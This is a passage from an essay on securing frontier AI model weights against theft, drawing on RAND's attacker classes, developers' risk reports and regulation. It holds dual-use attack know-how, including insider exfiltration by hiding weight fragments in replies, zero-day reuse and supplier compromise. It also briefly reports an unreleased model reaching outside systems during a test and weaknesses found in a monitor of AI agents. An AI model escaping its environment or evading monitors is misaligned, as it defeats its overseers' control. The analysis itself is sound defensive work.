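One dishonest engineer with one account could take only 12 gigabytes in a year and would need about 21 years to take the compressed model, so the personal limit does stop a lone insider. It doesn't stop someone who can use many accounts at once, such as an attacker who can forge the identity provider's statements or an administrator who can create accounts. The limit on the total data leaving the protected environment therefore matters more than the limit for each person. A company can enforce the total limit at the network connection, either by keeping its bandwidth too low to exceed the limit or by counting all the data that crosses it, whichever account sends it. The count has to include machine accounts, which would otherwise be the obvious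 way around the limit.

Output limits don't prevent the theft of small secrets. If Ding's 1,255 PDFs averaged one megabyte each, they came to about 1.3 gigabytes over a year, far below an allowance of one gigabyte a month. Such a tight limit also can't apply to the servers that answer customers. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 400 kilobytes is about 100,000 tokens, and a popular model produces far more than that in an hour. Those servers need software that can send out only the model's answers, and a second person needs to approve changes to that software, because an insider who could rewrite it alone might hide pieces of the weights in the replies.

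### Outsiders in an employee's session

These controls also limit an outsider who has an engineer's session token, because the outsider's requests to the weight store come from the engineer's account. If CircleCI had required a second employee to approve new production tokens, its attacker would also have had to fool that employee.

An outsider with a stolen session is in some ways easier to stop than an insider, because the outsider doesn't know which requests are normal on that team and can't use a friendship to hurry an approval. But an outsider may hold several sessions at once and has no job to lose. Controls on insiders can also help stop outsiders with stolen sessions, so they are worth having even at a company that trusts its staff completely, or at one of the AI developers that exclude some insiders from the threats they promise to stop.

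### The cost to research

The main drawback is that researchers lose time. If 50 people share a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, each gets eight kilobytes, or two to three pages of plain text. A single chart saved as an image can be larger than that.

People who study how models work inside would feel it most. They record the model's internal values as it reads a text. Take a model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes a number. One token then yields

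$$100 \times 10{,}000 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{MB}$$

and at 400 kilobytes an hour it would take five hours to get the record of that single token out. The analysis has to run inside the protected environment instead, with only the conclusions leaving. That is workable, but the company must then provide good tools in there, and a researcher can't take an odd result home on a laptop to look at over the weekend. Much of this work is safety research, which the company presumably doesn't want to slow down.

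Approvals also take time. If a training run crashes at three in the morning, the engineer on call needs a second person awake to give approval. Companies also have good reasons to move whole copies of the weights, such as to a new data centre, and each move needs an exception to the output limit. The more often this happens, the more used approvers get to allowing terabyte-sized transfers. A company can reduce the number of exceptions by planning these moves in advance and giving them a separate route with its own approvers, so that a request for a whole copy at any other time stands out.

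## Expert assessments: strong login against state attackers

No state is confirmed to have stolen a leading model's weights, so the best available evidence on how a security key would hold up against a state is the judgement of people who have attacked or defended comparable targets. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the source of the attacker classes and security levels, is still the fullest collection of these judgements.

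### Thirty-two experts and five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 people. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The other 18 were current or former employees of leading AI companies. This group knows the systems best, but the companies would have to pay for whatever the study recommended.

RAND used the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They range from exploiting old software to a military takeover of the building. RAND found real examples of most of them. For a few advanced ones, it relied on several experts who said such attacks had happened but the evidence wasn't public, so outsiders can't check those claims.

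RAND then sorted attackers by what they can spend on one operation:

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state's support | A year | Up to $10 million |
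| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes describe individual operations, so a half-hearted attempt by a capable group counts as OC2. Insiders have far less money and skill than a crime syndicate, but RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

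### How likely each attack is to work

The experts helped RAND score every attack vector for every class. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores that bear on login and the ways around it:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, including phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
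| Finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to many such flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Stealing secrets that undermine the login system, such as signing keys | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting at devices outside the office | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

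For an OC2 attacker, only two vectors on the list score above 3: social engineering and exploiting a flaw that the victim could have fixed with an update. A company that requires security keys and installs updates promptly therefore takes away this attacker's best options.

Security keys hinder an OC5 attacker much less. Twenty of the 38 attack vectors score 5 for that class, and 19 of those would remain even if security keys stopped all social engineering, which they don't.

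RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, where staff log in with a password and a code or app. The social engineering score therefore applies to a company that doesn't yet use security keys. A well-defended AI company should do better on that row and many of the others. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker a useful step closer to the weights, so a score of 5 doesn't mean an 80% chance of stealing them.

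The scores are also less exact than they look in a table. RAND asked experts for estimates, showed them its tentative scores, and then held workshops where they could debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Seeing the tentative scores may have moved later answers closer to them, and RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it, but this check is useful only where cases are public.

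Experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about states, and about attacks through suppliers, people and physical access. So the claim that strong login helps against opportunists has broad support, but the exact scores in the two right-hand columns are less certain. Secrecy makes this uncertainty hard to reduce, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about. If so, public cases understate what states can do, although people who have spent their careers on such attacks may also overestimate how common they are.

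### What each security level adds

RAND matched each class with a security level and listed the measures a company would roughly need to reach it. Security keys enter at SL2:

| Level | Login | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Password with a text code or app | Regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Security key for sensitive interactions | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
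| SL3 | As SL2 | Few people with access, restricted interfaces, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | As SL2, from devices the network has verified | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | As SL4, with no way to recover a lost key | Isolated network, armed guards, nobody working alone |

SL2 does not cover insiders. Above that level, the login requirements change little, and almost everything RAND adds would still help if the attacker had already logged in. The one large change to login comes at SL5, where losing a key means losing the data it protects. This rule is harsh, but it removes the account recovery process that attackers exploit by calling the help desk.

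At SL3, RAND suggests allowing no more than 20 people to copy the weights and having security staff review sensitive actions before they happen. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours before approval. An attacker who has taken over several engineers' laptops can't propose a change from one and approve it from another overnight.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their opinions about the higher levels ranged from thinking SL3 would be enough against everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable. The most controversial measures were those that would reduce productivity most, so some of the disagreement may be about what security is worth as well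 as what works.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

### What a state has besides phishing

A software maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. Attackers can buy such flaws, called zero-days, for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, according to RAND. They can stay useful for years; in one earlier RAND study, a median of five years passed between an attacker finding a flaw and an outsider discovering it. An attacker with a zero-day in the browser or operating system may get onto an engineer's laptop without tricking anyone, then wait for the engineer to log in.

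The number of flaws an attacker has matters as much as having one at all. A company might catch an attacker who has two zero-days, because its monitoring still works after the first defence fails, but an attacker with fifty can break the monitoring software too. Large states can build up such a stock through their own researchers, by law or by theft. RAND notes that Chinese hackers obtained one flaw used by the US National Security Agency at least four years before the flaw's public discovery.

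The price of breaking a defence can overstate how well it protects against a state, which can reuse an attack without paying for it again. If a working attack on the Chrome browser costs $500,000, using it on 50 targets brings the cost down to $10,000 each. The main deterrent to reuse is the risk that somebody notices the attack and the maker fixes the flaw. A state therefore has reason to save its best tools for valuable targets, which would probably include the weights of a leading model.

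States can also influence suppliers in ways that criminals rarely can. For decades, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world. The agencies weakened the machines so that they could read customers' messages, which no login rule would have prevented.

A state can train someone for years before they apply for a job, and the training doesn't have to be for one particular company. Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's biological research institute, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. A state can also threaten an employee's relatives, or start with a small favour and later use it for blackmail. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to reveal whom they work for. A recruiter can approach an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast by posing as a campaigner who wants to slow it down.

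A state's agent could also enter an engineer's hotel room during a conference and tamper with their laptop, which is usually easier than cloning the security key beside it. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

The Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme combined several of these means to reach an enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. The attackers used at least four zero-days, and press reports that RAND cites describe hacked suppliers and a recruited insider. The route to the centrifuges did not include a login page that a security key could have protected.

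### One campaign and ten

Some invented numbers show why having several routes matters so much. Suppose that a state runs a campaign against an AI company and tries five routes. Phishing succeeds in 30% of campaigns, malware in 10%, a supplier in 8%, an insider in 5% and the identity provider in 2%. Any one of them is enough to reach the weights. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

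$$1 - (0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.92 \times 0.95 \times 0.98) \approx 46\%$$

Suppose the company introduces security keys and they stop phishing completely. The first factor becomes 1 and the chance falls to 23%, which is a very good result for one purchase.

But a state can come back. The chance of at least one success in ten campaigns is

$$1 - (1 - 0.46)^{10} \approx 99.8\%$$

before the keys, and

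$$1 - (1 - 0.23)^{10} \approx 93\%$$

after them. The attacker needs about 4.4 campaigns on average for a first success instead of 2.2. Security keys have doubled the state's costs, but a state that is willing to pay twice still gets the weights.

If the attacker is instead an opportunist who only phishes, buying the same keys cuts the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds from 97% to zero.

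To bring the state's chance of success over ten campaigns below 10%, the company would need to cut the chance per campaign to about 1%. With phishing already eliminated, it would have to make each of the four remaining routes roughly 24 times less likely to work.

#### What independence hides

The calculation assumes that each campaign's outcome is independent of the others, but the campaigns all target the same company, and one that repelled the first nine may be good at defence. Suppose that this attacker cannot enter half of all companies, and that each campaign against the other half succeeds 46% of the time. The average success rate for one campaign is still 23%, but at least one of ten campaigns would succeed against only about half of companies, instead of 93%. Outsiders cannot tell beforehand which half a company belongs to, and its own security team may not know either.

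Other links between attempts help the attacker. A failed campaign can still reveal which software the company uses and who approves requests. The attacker can also move money from phishing to other methods, much as Storm-0558 changed methods when its forged tokens stopped working. If the extra effort raised malware's success rate from 10% to 20%, one campaign would succeed 31% of the time after the company introduced keys, and the company would lose about a third of the benefit it expected.

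An attacker might also need to combine routes, for example by using a supplier to plant malware and an insider to get the data out. Adding such routes as if each were enough on its own makes theft look too easy. But a single weakness, such as an administrator who controls both the laptops and the identity provider, can open two routes at once. The 93% figure is therefore not a forecast, and the calculation supports only the narrower point that blocking the most common route can help a great deal against one attempt but rather little against a patient attacker who has other routes.

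#### Several independent layers

RAND recommends putting several independent layers of defence in front of the weights to defend against attackers who can exploit many unknown flaws. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed completely. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers attack each layer separately, and the company must treat the failure of any layer as a security failure, even if the others held.

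Say that an attacker has an even chance of breaking any one layer. With $n$ independent layers, the chance of breaking them all in one campaign is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

which is 25% for two layers, 6% for four and 0.4% for eight. Over ten campaigns these become 94%, 48% and 4%. The fourth layer looks generous against one attempt and much less so against ten.

However, a company can't get eight layers by buying eight products. If the products all run on the same operating system, one zero-day may get through several of them. A security key is at best part of one layer. Requiring the same key for five systems doesn't make five layers, because an attacker who controls the engineer's laptop can get the engineer to approve each login.

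### When states guess passwords

State hackers usually use ordinary methods, such as phishing emails and lists of common passwords, because they have no reason to use a zero-day when an easier method works. RAND cites a Google report that state hackers consistently exploit weak passwords. On this view, strong login also defends against states, because it blocks the methods they use most often.

Midnight Blizzard's break-in at Microsoft supports that objection. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the hackers of Russia's SVR, the intelligence service behind the SolarWinds campaign. In late November 2023 they tried a few common passwords against many accounts, slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. One password worked on an old test account that had no second factor.

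They used that account to reach an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. They then used the application to create more applications and give them access to staff email. By the time Microsoft noticed, on January 12, 2024, the hackers had read emails of senior executives and of security and legal staff, apparently looking at first for what Microsoft knew about them. In March Microsoft said the hackers had also used secrets found in the emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems.

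A security key on the test account would have stopped the attacker from logging in with a guessed password. The defence can be simple, but it has to cover every account, including forgotten ones. Microsoft now reports 99.97% coverage, which would still leave out 30 of 100,000 accounts, and an attacker who tries every account will find them.

The case is weaker evidence that a security key would have kept the SVR out of Microsoft. The SolarWinds campaign had already shown that the SVR was capable of harder attacks, and it chose to guess passwords when that was enough. The hackers also kept trying after Microsoft discovered the break-in, and Microsoft saw up to ten times as many password-guessing attempts in February 2024 as in January.

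Strong login is still worth having against a service like the SVR. It forces the service to use scarcer tools, which take longer to prepare and which the defender may discover and make useless. It also blocks many attempts, which gives the security team more time for the rest. Security keys probably make every operation harder for a state and stop the low-priority ones, but RAND's class OC5 consists of the operations a state cares about most.

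### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND described SL5 only as a rough benchmark. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have begun to turn that benchmark into requirements. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first draft of the standard, version 0.1, appeared in March 2026.

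It puts the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature may run there, and nobody can type commands into a live programming session. The connection out of each enclave is physically too slow to carry the weights in any useful time, so people have to carry larger transfers on encrypted storage devices. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each line between sites on the wider network, so that a flaw in one product isn't enough to break the encryption.

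The rooms have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety rules require them. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

The only control in the draft's chapter on identification and authentication concerns chips, not how people log in. The processors that run the model have to prove their identity to each other with keys built into the hardware before they exchange data. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and redesigned chips, whereas a company can buy security keys in a week. Thiergart and colleagues also expect companies to add most of the controls from existing high-security government standards, so the omission doesn't mean they think security keys are unnecessary.

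Thiergart and colleagues had better access to practitioners than most people who write such documents. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though those named don't necessarily agree with every requirement. The team still doesn't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from a state. If none can, training one model across several distant sites may become impractical.

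The lower levels need similar work. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still suggested a project to define what each security level requires and how a company could verify that it complies. Until this is done, two companies that both claim SL3 may have quite different defences.

### Cheaper attacks with AI

In 2024, RAND rated many ways around login as out of reach for weaker attackers. Newer ratings suggest that some are now within reach. For their July 2026 report on protecting research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about 44 attack vectors. The experts considered social engineering, exposed credentials and attacks through software packages feasible even for amateurs (OC1). In 2024, RAND had scored outside code at only 1 for amateurs and 2 for OC2.

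The two sets of ratings aren't comparable, although they appear to show a sharp rise and the TanStack attack seems to support it. Know-how is easier to steal than weights, and the method also changed. In the later study, experts answered yes or no, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. An attack can therefore get the top score even if all 20 experts think it has only a 55% chance of working, because all 20 may answer yes.

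The workshop also took place in May 2025, so its ratings can't fully reflect what AI has changed since. In 2024, RAND's experts marked social engineering, password guessing and attacks on AI software as areas that might change very quickly. They may have been wrong not to include finding unknown flaws.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the same agent against about 30 targets, with the agent doing 80% to 90% of the work. The group got into only a few of them, and the agent sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which sells the agent but had little to gain from admitting the misuse.

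Cathedral's October 2026 test of Anthropic raises more concern about what the weaker classes of attacker can do. RAND had scored this kind of work, finding a way through commercial business software, at 2 for a lone professional. Cathedral's staff weren't amateurs, but less than 12 hours of work by a start-up's agents looks much more like an OC2 operation than a state one.

If flaws in ordinary software become cheap to find, security keys will stop fewer opportunists. Take the one who could only phish, and whom the keys shut out completely in the example above. Give that person an AI agent that makes malware work in 10% of attempts, and ten attempts succeed

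$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

of the time, with every employee using a security key.

AI can't own a supplier for decades, arrest an employee's brother or walk into a hotel room, so it doesn't give such a person everything a state has. States can use the same agents, so they may keep their lead even as everyone's attacks get cheaper. Defenders can also use them to find and fix flaws, which would bring the 10% back down if they install the fixes before an attacker's agent finds the same flaws.

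## What AI developers and regulators say strong login is for

Anthropic publishes more about protecting its weights than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does, and it describes a modest role for security keys. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists them among ten notable controls, for "reducing the risk of credential theft through fake login pages". OpenAI mentions only multi-factor login, and Google DeepMind's safety framework doesn't discuss login. Governments also differ in how specifically they address login.

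### Anthropic's ten controls

Several of the other nine controls matter only once someone gets past the login. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and lets only approved software run on staff devices. It also refuses sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, which it says is meant to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, compared with every 12 hours at Safe.

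Anthropic also checks the key a second time, when someone requests access to the weights. In October 2024 it planned to require a fresh hardware key prompt, a justification and a colleague's approval (multiparty authorization) before granting access. By May 2025 it had built these requirements into ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), the set of protections it introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's report on ASL-3, the permission also expires automatically.

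### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, activist hackers and "basic" insiders. The 2025 report also includes state-sponsored groups when their attacks aren't aimed at anyone in particular. The February 2026 report excludes:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, which can build new attacks from unknown software flaws;
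- sophisticated insiders.

The scope therefore includes a Russian intelligence service's campaign to try common passwords at thousands of companies, but not an operation that the same service designs for Anthropic.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, even an engineer with no talent for deception. The exclusion therefore applies to the employees who could most easily steal the weights.

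Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision, and announced eight days later that it had activated ASL-3. It may have just wanted to describe the standard accurately before claiming to meet it, but the new standard was easier to meet than the old one.

The approval rule also applies to insiders. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff. But Anthropic doesn't promise that these measures will be enough.

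Anthropic kept the same exclusions in its next Risk Report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer can currently stop the excluded attackers. Anthropic also expects weight theft to become more tempting as it closes other ways to exploit its models, such as training a rival model on their answers. This is the displacement argument again, with attackers moving from the product to the weights.

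The figure of about ten groups may not last. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A small gang with a model like that would not have a state's resources, so Anthropic's exclusion wouldn't cover it, and Anthropic would have promised to stop a kind of attack that it now mostly excludes.

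### Recommendations above the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security roughly at RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop most state operations, for models that could replace the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons. For its own models at that threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

Anthropic's reason is that it can't make the world safe alone. If careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. This argument is about whether to keep building models. It applies less clearly to security, because better protection makes a company's own weights safer whatever its rivals do. Still, a thief who can take a similar model from a less secure company gains little from attacking a more secure one, so the benefit to the public depends partly on other companies' security.

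Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before the July 1, 2027 target date for its main security goal, which is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. In its roadmap, Anthropic says it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

### Limits on outgoing data

In 2025 Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. It hopes eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very hard to copy the weights before someone noticed.

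Its published descriptions give no rate, but the aim implies one. If the weights have size $S$ and the company needs time $d$ to notice a theft, the limit $r$ has to satisfy

$$r < \frac{S}{d}$$

To keep two terabytes of weights from being copied out before anyone notices, a company that takes 13 days to notice, as CircleCI did, needs a limit below about 1.8 megabytes a second. A company that takes 19 months, as Google did with Ding's first uploads, needs a limit below 40 kilobytes a second. (Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut both figures to a quarter.) A limit that looks strict can therefore be far too loose for a company with slow detection. RAND's suggested limit for SL3 is more than 300 times stricter than 40 kilobytes a second.

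Anthropic has said it may eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. According to *Previous goals*, an archive of its roadmap, the company planned to finish a first analysis by May 15, 2026, but postponed it to September 30 so staff could work on broader security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built test environments and was measuring how much they slowed people down, but it had not focused on the accompanying physical security. It plans to run some models for users in isolated environments soon.

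In June 2025, OpenAI listed controls on outgoing data among its weight protections, also without giving a rate. In August 2026 it announced tighter network access, stronger encryption and other weight protections for Astra, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tightened network access across its research systems because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. OpenAI's immediate worry was a model getting out on its own, but closing network connections also makes weights harder to steal.

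### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on login and attackers

OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that it protects unreleased weights with encryption, monitoring and access controls such as multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logs. "Multi-factor" could mean a security key or a code sent by text message, and a relay attack defeats the code.

The wording doesn't show that OpenAI's engineers use codes, because a company may well have a control that its policy document leaves out. For example, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names no login method, yet Google has required security keys for all staff since 2017.

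In its security goals, OpenAI lists what it protects (weights, training data, customer data) and where the risks are (networks, devices, staff), but not which attackers it expects to stop. After an earlier policy, the blog ailabwatch asked OpenAI to name those attackers and pointed to Anthropic's list as a model (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*).

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, recommending SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. Because RAND ties each level to a class of attacker, these recommendations do indicate which attackers security should stop. But they are meant for the whole field, and Google DeepMind says its own adoption may depend on what others do.

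### What governments ask for

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024 by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the clearest official advice on login. It recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor login and isolating the storage of weights. The guidance is voluntary, doesn't specify how capable an attacker these measures should stop, and is meant mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. The agencies' 2025 guidance on AI data security supplements it but covers data, not weights. The White House made phishing-resistant login compulsory in 2022, but only for federal agencies.

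The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code requires multi-factor login for access to weights, but the login doesn't have to be phishing-resistant. It does require each company to name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, and outsiders who don't work for a state. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum for all companies.

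Anthropic has signed the code. The company's exclusion of every employee who can request access to the weights is somewhat at odds with a rule that explicitly mentions insiders, though the code gives each company considerable room to define its own goal.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't require a particular login method, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

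This rule makes published promises more trustworthy, but it may also make them vaguer. A company that writes "every account requires a security key" breaks its promise if one forgotten account lacks a key. The phrase in OpenAI's framework, "appropriate security mitigations", is much harder to violate. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet the Californian and European rules, and OpenAI (2026) says in the announcement that some of its internal practices go further.

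New York passed a similar law in December 2025. In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering theft and insider threats among other risks. That could eventually lead to specific requirements, but only for companies that sell to the military.

| Document | Login it names | Attackers it names | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report, February 2026 | Hardware security keys | Most non-state attackers; excludes targeted state operations and insiders with weight access | Company's own standard |
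| OpenAI, governance framework | Multi-factor | None in its security goals | Written to meet legal requirements |
| Google DeepMind, safety framework | None | Those of RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | Recommendation |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Phishing-resistant | No set level | Advice |
| EU code of practice | Multi-factor | Each company names its own, including insiders | Voluntary way to comply with a law |
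| California's act | None | Insiders and outsiders, no set level | Law |

### What outsiders have checked

All these company documents are better evidence of what a developer intends than of what it does. Writing one isn't difficult, and METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, offers a free template based mainly on the EU code.

A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026. The commentary on the August report adds that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. The filters screened the model's answers and had nothing to do with login. But as far as anyone knows, Anthropic had described the safeguard in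 good faith, and for eleven months that description was wrong for part of its traffic. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the failure itself.

The most common outside check is a commercial audit. Anthropic holds an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and OpenAI aligns its programme with the same ISO standard and has SOC 2 evaluations. An ISO 27001 auditor examines how a company manages its security, while a SOC 2 Type 2 auditor tests whether the controls the company described worked over a period of months. An auditor could confirm that staff log in with security keys, but neither audit requires the company to withstand a particular class of attacker.

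Outside experts have also tested Anthropic's defences directly. The company says early audits of its ASL-3 design produced important suggestions and professional testers simulate attacks on it, but the 2025 report doesn't give the results of those attacks. Cathedral's break-in to Anthropic's business systems is one of the few outside tests the public has heard much about.

Reviews of the Risk Reports have not filled this gap. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which is separate from the appendix on weight security. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

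Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, but the policy doesn't require experience in breaking into companies. A separate yearly review covers Anthropic's compliance with its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

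The public can't check much from the documents either. In February, Anthropic blacked out a note on one of its ten controls, the approval rule. By August, according to the commentary, it had blacked out caveats on six of the ten, without saying which. There is good reason to hide the caveats, because attackers would like to read them, but outsiders can't tell whether the security-key rule has exceptions.

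Giving independent evaluators deeper access may help, and Anthropic says in its October roadmap that it recently committed to embedding them in the company. They might find the kinds of problems that someone from METR found in February and March 2026, when three weeks of attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents turned up several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. A similar exercise against the weight store would provide more evidence about its security than another list of controls.

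### A named control or a security goal

Regulators could require a particular control, such as phishing-resistant login for everyone who can access the weights. An inspector could check this in a day or two by listing the accounts and trying to log in to each with a password and a code. The rule would be cheap to follow, leave little room for dispute, and remove the ambiguity in the term "multi-factor".

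Regulators could instead require a result, such as protection against criminal gangs, and let companies decide how to achieve it. Anthropic's experience favours this approach. Early versions of its policy contained both goals and lists of required controls, but the company dropped the lists as "overly rigid". A fixed list also goes out of date. One written in 2015 might have required codes sent by text message, and companies might still be using them to comply.

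Outsiders can hardly test a goal like "highly protected against most attackers". Nobody has agreed how much protection counts as "high", and a company that hasn't noticed a theft can sincerely believe it has met the goal.

When a rule names a specific control, people can mistake that control for the goal. A company could give every engineer a security key, pass the inspection and tell its board that the weights are safe, while anyone with a supplier's token could open the same storage without logging in. Passing could even make the weights less secure if the company then spent less on protecting the routes that the rule doesn't mention.

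The EU code tries to combine the two approaches. A company names the attackers it is defending against and follows a list of measures, but may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. This avoids much of the rigidity but leaves an inspector to judge whether the replacement is as good.

A regulator could also check the control and the goal separately. For the control, the company would report how many accounts can still log in without a security key, and an auditor would confirm the number. For the goal, outside testers would start with access that a security key can't prevent, such as a logged-in session on an engineer's laptop or a token stolen from a supplier, and try to copy a dummy file the size of the weights. The company would then publish which class of attacker the testers imitated, how far they got and how long it took anyone to notice.
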